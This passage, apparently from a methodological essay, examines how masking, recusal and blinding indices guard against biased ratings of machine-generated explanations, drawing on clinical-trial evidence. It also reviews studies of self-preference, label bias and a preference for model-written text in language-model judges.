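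Twelve people recruited through Prolific each ranked three explanations for each of ten claims. One explanation came from an ordinary prompt and two from versions of CLUE. The researchers labelled them "Explanation A", "Explanation B" and "Explanation C", and put them in a new random order for each claim.

The letters, however, seem to have stayed with the same methods throughout. The instructions warned participants that the three explanations would move around, so they might need to watch "which is which". A participant who liked Explanation B on the first two claims could have looked for it on the other eight. The rankings would then no longer have been independent judgements of ten separate texts, even though the participant would not have known who made B. Using new codes for every claim, as in the invented key, avoids this problem.

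Masking also can't strengthen a weak result. On helpfulness, the better version of CLUE had an average rank of 1.87 and the ordinary prompt 2.03, where lower is better. With 120 rankings, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Agreement between participants was below 0.1 on 16 of the 20 measures, where 1 is complete agreement.

Shuffling can still favor one system by chance. If a study has 40 items and three systems, a random order will put each system first about 13 times, but anything from 8 to 19 would not be unusual. Shuffling separately for each rater evens this out. When Loakman and Lin repeated the study of PolitiFact explanations, they kept the original study's shuffled order. That is sensible because a replication should change as little as possible, but if one system benefited from its positions in the original study, it would have benefited in the replication too.

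### Does masking prevent favouring?

The case for masking is that it prevents raters from recognising a system's explanations, which they would have to do to favour that system.

For deliberate favouring, the need for recognition is real, and it can be put in numbers. Suppose an entrant adds $b$ points to every explanation they believe is their own. They correctly identify a share $p$ of their own system's explanations, and mistake a share $q$ of their rivals' explanations for their own. With five raters, four of them honest, the entrant's system gains a lead of

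$$\frac{b\,(p-q)}{5}$$

If the entrant adds one point each time, the results are:

| What the entrant can do | $p$ | $q$ | Lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the names | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Recognise the style fairly well | 70% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Only guess, picking one explanation in five | 20% | 20% | 0 |

So masking doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Anything that makes an entrant's guesses worse reduces the unfair lead in proportion.

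Entrants often guess correctly which explanations their own system wrote, though, because they know its habits. A developer who had spent months trying to stop a ComVE system from writing bare negations would recognise them immediately, even with bullet points removed. Language models used as raters may also recognise their own text.

Masking fails when a rater is an entrant who has read their own system's answers to the test items. In many competitions, teams run their own systems and submit the output, so they can search their copy for the explanation on the screen. If the BUT-FIT team, which had scored some of its own output, had also served as official raters for the same ComVE sentences, codes would have hidden very little from them. Organisers can avoid this by collecting the systems and running them on items that no team has seen. An entrant could still train a system to use a rare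 phrase as a signature, which a program that strips formatting would not remove.

Masking works well alongside recusal. Entrants have seen less of their rivals' output than of their own system's, so they will find it harder to pick out the rival they most want to beat.

Masking does not stop teams from favouring their own system out of sincere taste. A team that likes short explanations, and whose system writes them, will score its own explanations highly even without recognising them. A fully masked competition can therefore still end with every entrant preferring their own system.

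### Two authors and 63 sentences

Bojar and colleagues ran a small experiment on this question, using machine translation. Their reanalysis of the 2010 WMT competition had found conflicting results for two systems that translated English into Czech. CU-Bojar ranked higher officially, beating or tying with other systems in 65.6% of comparisons, against 60.1% for CU-Tecto. But in the 81 rankings that included both, raters preferred CU-Tecto 37 times and CU-Bojar 29 times, with 15 ties.

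The two systems had learned their vocabulary from the same translated texts but worked very differently. CU-Bojar used Moses, a statistical translation toolkit. CU-Tecto analysed the grammar of the English sentence in depth and built a Czech sentence from that analysis, so its output was mostly grammatical but often used the wrong words. A person who knew both systems would have had some clues about which one produced a translation.

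The researchers asked each system's main author to compare the two translations of all 63 sentences from those rankings, without saying which system had produced which translation. Four more people then did the same.

| Rater | Preferred CU-Bojar | Preferred CU-Tecto | CU-Bojar's lead | Both fine | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of CU-Bojar | 23 | 18 | +5 | 4 | 18 |
| Author of CU-Tecto | 11 | 18 | −7 | 7 | 27 |
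| D | 32 | 20 | +12 | 2 | 9 |
| A | 24 | 23 | +1 | 5 | 11 |
| Z | 25 | 27 | −2 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 12 | −2 | 5 | 36 |

Each author preferred their own system, one by 23 to 18 and the other by 18 to 11. Bojar and colleagues conclude that each author "unwittingly recognized his system", but they infer this from the totals and don't report asking either author to guess which system produced each translation.

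The totals are weak evidence. A rater who tossed a coin for each of 41 sentences would produce a split at least as uneven as 23 to 18 about half the time. With 29 sentences, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 11 would occur about 26% of the time.

Comparing the two authors sentence by sentence gives a sharper test. CU-Bojar's author judged CU-Bojar more favourably than the other author did on 17 sentences and less favourably on 7. On the remaining 39, their preferences matched. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about 6% of the time, so the authors probably did lean in different directions.

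However, the two authors rarely preferred opposite systems. They did so only twice, and both times each chose their own. Most of the difference came from strictness. CU-Tecto's author rejected both translations of 27 sentences. CU-Bojar's author had a preference on 15 of these, choosing CU-Bojar ten times and CU-Tecto five times.

The other four raters also disagreed with each other. D preferred CU-Bojar by 12 sentences, a bigger margin than either author gave their own system. C and Z each preferred CU-Tecto by 2, which puts them 14 sentences away from D, while the two authors were 12 apart. The paper doesn't say who the four were, and some may have been colleagues with loyalties of their own. But if they were neutral, two people with nothing to gain can differ as much as the two authors did.

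Raters sometimes disagreed for reasons unrelated to either system. One English sentence said that a company called FCC had awarded a tunnel contract, while the official Czech translation said that FCC had been awarded it. Three of the six raters compared the two systems' translations with the English and called both fine. The other three compared them with the official translation and called both wrong. All six raters gave the same verdict on only 24% of the sentences. Bojar and colleagues attributed the disagreement to people having "different preferences".

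This sample is too small to separate bias towards one's own system from sincere taste. More sentences would give a more precise measure of how much each author favoured their own system, but wouldn't explain why. More authors would help somewhat, because if taste were unrelated to authorship, some would prefer a rival's system. But authors tend to build what they like, so even if many preferred their own systems, the reason could be sincere taste.

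A better design would have each author guess, after scoring, which translation was their own. If an author preferred their own system just as often when they failed to recognise it, the likely cause would be taste. If the preference appeared only when they recognised it, they would more likely be favouring their own work. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the translations an author recognises may also be the ones closest to the style they like.

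### Asking raters to guess

The same question tests whether masking worked. Medical researchers ask it at the end of clinical trials, where masking usually goes by the name of blinding. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004), in *Assessment of blinding in clinical trials*, proposed an index that turns the answers into a number between −1 and 1:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}+\text{don't know}}$$

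Suppose an entrant looks at 40 explanations from their own system, mixed with others, and says whether each is theirs. They are right about 24, wrong about 8 and don't know about 8. The index is

$$\frac{24-8}{40}=0.4$$

Random guessing would give an index of 0, and guessing correctly every time would give 1. If the 40 guesses are independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.4 runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, so this entrant almost certainly did better than chance, but how much better is unclear.

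Researchers disagree about how high the index can go before masking has failed. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, which examines acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, which reports a chiropractic trial, accepts values up to 0.30. The two thresholds would therefore classify an index of 0.25 differently.

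"Don't know" answers pull the index towards 0. An older index treated them as much stronger evidence that blinding had worked. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that Bang and colleagues disagreed with this because people who have a suspicion may still say "don't know" out of caution. Researchers can follow up by asking for a best guess.

One index is not enough, because the entrant may simply claim any good explanation as their own. Trials have a similar problem with wishful thinking, when patients in both groups believe they got the real treatment. Researchers therefore calculate the index separately for each group. Here are two invented entrants, each of whom judged 40 of their own system's explanations and 40 of a rival's:

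| Entrant | Own: right, wrong, don't know | Index | Rival's: right, wrong, don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the system | 24, 8, 8 | 0.4 | 24, 8, 8 | 0.4 |
| Claims most things | 24, 8, 8 | 0.4 | 8, 24, 8 | −0.4 |

The second entrant called 24 of the 40 explanations "mine" in each set, so they couldn't tell the sets apart. Averaging each entrant's two indices gives 0.4 for the first, who recognises the system, and 0 for the second.

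The average is also safer when there are many systems. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* objects that Bang's index assumes people are equally likely to guess either way under perfect blinding. An entrant who knows that only one explanation in five is theirs has good reason to say "not mine" most of the time. If they always said it, the index would be −1 for their own explanations and 1 for their rivals'. These values look alarming, but their average is 0. When nobody answers "don't know", the average equals $p-q$, which determines how large an unfair lead the entrant can gain.

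A high index doesn't prove that identifying information leaked. If one system is known to be much better than the rest, a rater can identify its explanations by their quality. Asking raters to explain each guess helps, since "I remember this sentence" points to a different problem from "this one was the best". Researchers should ask only after all the scores are in, because the question encourages raters to think about who wrote each explanation.

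### Evidence from clinical trials

The best measurements of the effect of blinding come from medicine. In many trials, an assessor scores something subjective, such as the depth of a patient's wrinkles, and may hope the new treatment works.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had scored the same outcome on the same scale. They could combine 16 trials with 2,854 patients. The treatments had an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations by the blinded assessors' scores. The unblinded assessors' scores added another 0.23, which made the benefit look 68% larger (confidence interval 14% to 230%). If scores on ComVE's scale had a standard deviation of one point, a bias of that size would add 0.23 points, more than the gap between first and third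 place.

The bias varied widely across the 16 trials. Unblinded assessors were more optimistic in 10 of them, while in several others the lack of blinding made little difference. Hróbjartsson and colleagues suggest that some conscientious assessors overcompensate and end up favouring the control group. They also warn against treating rater agreement as a substitute for blinding. The trial with the largest bias, which compared two wrinkle fillers, used a scale with a reported reliability of 0.87.

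In 10 of the trials, the blinded and unblinded assessors also used different procedures. In the wrinkle trial, for example, the blinded assessors looked at photographs while the unblinded one examined patients in person. In the six trials where both used the same procedure, the extra benefit was only 0.09, and the confidence interval included zero. Six trials are too few to show that the true bias is small, but the 68% may partly reflect the differences in procedure.

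Other researchers have compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials of similar treatments. This provides far more data, but the trials may also differ in other ways. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found that unblinded assessors had no effect on average, even for highly subjective outcomes. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled studies of both kinds and found a modest effect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no effect on estimates of side effects.

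Most of these results are ratios of odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that blinding made no difference. For treatment benefits, a ratio below 1 means that the benefit looked larger without blinding.

| Source | Comparison | Trials | Result without blinded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Within the same trials | 16 | Benefit 68% larger (14% to 230%) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Within the same trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
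| Pitre and colleagues | Between different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Between different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding* | Between different trials, side effects only | 858 | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

The comparisons within trials deserve more weight as evidence of whether the bias exists, because they hold the treatment and the patients nearly constant. Moustgaard and colleagues accept that these comparisons carry no major risk of confounding, but note that such trials are rare and may not be typical. They also list reasons their own method could miss a real effect, such as assessors in a "blinded" trial working out who got the treatment. They found no effect, but still recommend that researchers keep blinding.

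An entrant in a competition probably has a stronger motive to score with bias than the average medical assessor. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect assessors with a clear preference to show more bias than the average they found, which includes many neutral assessors. But a score for the unblinded assessor's involvement in the trial did not predict the bias, though with only 16 trials they could easily have missed a real link.

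*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* cites a finding by Hróbjartsson and colleagues that unblinded assessors over-rated treated patients instead of under-rating the others. Recusal would remove most of the harm if entrants behaved the same way. But entrants may also under-rate rivals, because they gain when a rival scores badly, whereas a doctor has no reason to under-rate the control group.

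*Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials* (1996) had people rate written reports of trials, which is closer to scoring explanations than examining a patient is. Ratings were significantly lower and more consistent when raters didn't know a report's source. Knowing the source seems to have made raters more generous, to varying degrees. Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but a rater who is more lenient towards well-known names would distort a ranking, while one who is equally lenient towards everyone would not.

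### What masking costs

Masking requires someone to prepare the codes, keep the key and stay out of the scoring, which is a burden for a team of three. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding takes significant resources and makes trials more complicated to run. Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider the cost of blinded assessors minor compared with the cost of a whole trial. Scoring explanations costs much less than a trial, so masking may take up a larger share of the budget, but a short program can do most of the coding and shuffling.

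Removing formatting and links to hide which system wrote an explanation can harm the evaluation. A numbered list may be the clearest way to explain a five-step calculation, so a program that turns every list into a paragraph penalises a system for using one appropriately. Links to evidence may also reveal which system wrote the explanation, but readers need them to check it.

Sun and colleagues kept this kind of layout. They highlighted the important parts of the claim and evidence in three colours, and used the same colours for the parts of each explanation that referred to them. The colours help readers follow the explanation, so they are worth keeping. But CLUE's instructions specified which passages the model should discuss, while the ordinary prompt let the model choose, so the pattern of colours might have helped an informed rater tell the methods apart. The risk was small because the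 participants were unfamiliar with the project, but it would have been serious if the researchers had rated the explanations themselves.

Hiding the source can also remove context that the task requires. In a simulatability test, readers predict a model's next answer from its past answers, so they can't do the task if every item has a new code. A fixed label such as "Model 6" hides the model's name but still shows which answers came from the same model, though readers will then form an opinion of that model.

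Researchers can check whether removing a feature, such as layout, changes the result by showing one group of neutral raters some explanations in their original layout and another group the same explanations in plain text. If both groups rank the systems in the same order, the plain-text version is safe to use when entrants are the raters. If a system ranks lower in plain text, its layout was part of what made its explanations good, and the researchers would do better to keep the layout and hire raters with no stake in the result.

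Careful editing can sometimes avoid the loss. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study that digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant from the surgeons who rated them. This made the ratings no less reliable and no harder to make. For their own review, they blanked out the results in PDF copies of the trial reports before two of the team judged how subjective each outcome was, and they report no accidental unmasking. In both cases, the raters didn't need the hidden part. But raters of explanations are scoring the wording itself, so editing out a recognisable style would change the explanation.

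## Language models as raters of explanations

Paying people for thousands of ratings can be too expensive, so many researchers now have a language model score the explanations, either alongside human raters or in their place. The model, called a judge, receives the rubric, the question and the explanation, and a program extracts the scores from its reply.

The main attraction of using a language model as a judge is its low cost. It also partly solves the problem Fadel raised about ComVE, that later researchers couldn't have the same raters score a new system, because anyone can rerun the same version of a model for as long as its developer offers it. And unlike BLEU, a judge can give a high score to a good reason that shares no words with a reference. But these advantages matter little if the judge's scores differ from people's, so researchers first test it on explanations that people have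 already rated.

### Testing a judge against people

Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, ran an early test on free-text explanations. They gathered 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5. The set included 500 existing explanations that GPT-3.5 had reworded to be more fluent, so that good writing wouldn't always go with good content. Five crowdworkers, from a hand-picked pool of 28, rated each explanation on eight criteria, such as whether its facts were true and whether it contained anything unnecessary. This took 140,000 ratings, enough to make a cheaper rater appealing.

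Four models then rated the same explanations, in most cases from a word-for-word copy of the workers' guidelines. The first test replaces one person with the model:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the five people.
2. Swap one randomly chosen person's ratings for the model's, and recalculate.
3. Repeat with other random choices (*ACORN* used 20 rounds) and average the results.

If alpha falls, the model's ratings differ from the human ratings more than the human ratings differ from each other. If alpha stays the same, the model is within the normal human range. If alpha rises, the model leans towards the majority view, which may mean losing the kind of dissenter who spots an error.

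The three larger models, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Mixtral, maintained or raised agreement on most criteria. The smaller Gemma-2 lowered it on all but three.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. Five raters form ten pairs, and replacing one rater changes only four of them. If two people agree at level $a$ on average, and the model agrees with a person at level $m$, the average over all ten pairs becomes

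$$0.6a+0.4m$$

A model that falls short of human agreement by 0.10 therefore lowers the average by only 0.04. When people hardly agree, even useless ratings lower the average only a little. If the model answers at random, agreement falls from 0.2 to 0.12 when $a$ is 0.2, and from 0.8 to 0.48 when $a$ is 0.8. Alpha isn't exactly an average over pairs, but it behaves similarly.

The second test compares the model's ratings with the human majority. *ACORN* measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the explanations in the same order. GPT-4o did best, averaging 0.72 across the criteria. The highest correlation any model reached was 0.93 for whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, but only 0.54 for whether it contains unnecessary information, so researchers interested in the latter would still have needed human raters.

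Brassard and colleagues also tried the models as extra raters. Adding a model to two human raters raised the correlation with the five-person majority by 0.019, to 0.83, while adding a third person instead raised it to 0.89. Adding a model to three human raters slightly lowered the correlation. The comparison with a third person slightly favors the person, whose votes, unlike the model's, had helped to decide the five-person majority. The researchers recommended using models during development and people for the final evaluation.

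### Researchers, crowdworkers and newer models

Those models date from 2024. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is a more recent comparison, but it used political texts instead of explanations. The texts came from 14 published studies, with 100 drawn from each. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes or used emotive rhetoric. Thirteen models and the paper's three authors, all doctoral students, answered from identical instructions. The students had no training and didn't discuss difficult texts, since the models couldn't do so either.

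The students' agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The table splits the studies in half by how well the students agreed. The second row leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse. The last two rows average all 13 models and show how often a model gave the same answer as one student when the other two students agreed with each other and when they didn't.

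| | Seven studies with higher agreement | Seven studies with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and the students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Model matches one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches one student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Nearly all the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and the models and students had trouble with the same texts. The 165 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 texts from one study, agreed with the students less than the models did.

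Clearer instructions helped people and most models. For the study on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote fuller definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smallest models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to language models. Their evidence supports this fairly well for sorting political texts, though they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. GPT-5.5 also helped to write the original instructions, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The conclusion is riskier to apply to explanations, because a model and a person can agree when both find a fluent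 falsehood convincing. The model may also have written the explanation it is scoring, whereas it did not write these political texts.

They also suggest that people first code a small random sample, then the texts on which several models disagree. This would save a lot of effort in scoring explanations too. The random sample is essential because the models can all make the same mistake, and without it nobody would check the explanations on which they agree. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, saw something similar when they compared model judges with human ratings of answers to Korean questions. Pooling the verdicts of several large models improved accuracy only slightly, and the pooled verdicts were still less accurate than GPT-4o's alone, apparently because the models' verdicts were so similar.

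### When a judge prefers its own answer

Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. The term describes a pattern in the scores and doesn't imply that the model has any concept of itself. A judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to distinguish self-preference from accurate scoring.

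An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summary from an unlabelled pair 73.5% of the time. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries also grew. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the study had no independent quality score for each summary.

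One solution is to use questions with right answers. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers is right each time:

| | Own answer right | Rival's answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80 | 20 |
| Judge chooses its own answer | 78 | 12 |

This invented judge chooses its own answer 90 times, but 78 of those choices are correct, so the total makes it look more biased than it is. It is more worrying that the judge chose its own answer in 12 of the 20 cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right.

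In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models preferred their own answers on mathematics, factual questions and programming, and how often they did so when those answers were wrong. Stronger models favoured their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But they were also more likely than weaker models to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of all mathematics comparisons, but in 86% of those where its answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

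Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, and might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the judge gave to its own answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 points. On factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

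Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. It remained mostly in larger models, and the Qwen figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. The researchers also retested the news summaries from 2024 and found that GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on GPT-5's judgement. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also relies on other models. It takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a reference score for quality that comes from other models.

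### True labels, false labels and no labels

If telling a judge who wrote a text changes its scores, hiding the source should help. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for this effect without any model-written prose, so that writing style couldn't reveal the source. Each of ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

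When the selections had no labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but most other judges liked Kimi's selections too. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, average self-preference was 0.003 points. This average excludes two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. Including them raised it to 0.18 points, but there was no significant effect in a further analysis of all ten judges that let self-preference vary between judges.

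The researchers then paired selections to which a judge had given similar scores, and showed each one labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

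The label moved scores by more than 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. For most judges, the "own" label raised scores and the other label lowered them. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the effect was smaller, at about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and it reversed for feasibility.

Model names also affect the scores that models give. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude score blog posts labelled with the true model name, a false one or none. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the post. Removing names is therefore at least as important for model judges as it is for people.

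### A preference for model-written text

A judge model may also favour model-written text in general, even when another company's model wrote it. That would bias a study that compares people's explanations with models' explanations.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with research papers. For each of 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, DeepSeek models wrote a paper on the same topic. The models made up the experimental results, but the researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three newer models then reviewed all the papers and scored them from 1 to 10. The win rates exclude ties.

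| Reviewer | Average, model-written | Average, human-written | Model-written paper wins | Human-written paper wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.77 | 5.44 | 47% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.86 | 5.69 | 42% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.79 | 5.65 | 43% | 29% |

All three reviewers favoured the model-written papers. The gap was largest for GPT-5.5, which has a different developer from the models that wrote the papers, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation. Style probably contributed. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that rise may be a fair reward for clearer writing.

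To test whether people shared the preference, the researchers chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science judged the pairs, two to a pair, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the model-written one in 33.3%.

The percentages correspond to 17 judgements against 10, with three ties. Tossing a coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The 15 largest gaps also tend to include the pairs on which the model reviewers were most mistaken, so human raters would probably have been less enthusiastic about those model-written papers than the models were anyway. The check shows that people didn't share the models' strong preference on these 15 pairs, but it provides little evidence about the other 85.

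Three of the 13 raters were co-authors of the study. Hiding authorship gave them some protection against bias, but they knew the study's purpose and may have recognised the generated papers by their style. Li and colleagues had removed figures, references and appendices to hide the source, and they acknowledge that this may have made the human papers seem less complete. That would have made the result they found less likely.

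### Which safeguards still work

Researchers can apply recusal to models by choosing a judge model whose developer made none of the systems in the study. This takes almost no effort and rules out self-preference in the narrow sense. However, *LLM-REVal* shows that it doesn't remove preferences shared by models from different developers, so comparing models' explanations with people's still requires human raters.

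Swapping the order works well with models, whose choices can depend heavily on it. Panickssery and colleagues found that reversing the order of two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, they recorded a tie, and if only one verdict was a tie, they used the other. Repeating an item also works better with a model than with a person, because each run can start without any record of the earlier ones.

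Control items remain useful if they contain the kind of mistake the judge is supposed to catch. Models easily pass simple attention checks, so these are no use. Son and colleagues had people insert false information and cultural errors into otherwise good answers, and the models used as judges in 2024 failed to mark those answers down. Newer models may do better, and a researcher can test this by planting an error in a few dozen explanations. It is also worth checking whether a judge's scores are nearly identical, which led Chae and colleagues to exclude two judges.

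Other safeguards for human raters don't carry over to models. Response time doesn't show whether a model has considered an explanation properly. Running one model five times doesn't provide five independent raters, because every run has the same biases. Chen and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent and Qwen models often got worse.

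Masking is only partly effective when the judge is a language model. Removing labels prevents the large effects they cause, but the judge may still recognise its own style, as some human entrants can. Asking it to guess the author of one text at a time is a poor test of whether it does. When GPT-4 saw summaries one at a time, it almost always answered that it had not written them, even when it had, yet it identified its own summaries much better than chance when shown pairs. Researchers can have a third model rewrite every text in a common style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. Rewriting an explanation, however, could fix a confusing sentence or drop a qualification, and the judge would then be scoring the third model's work.
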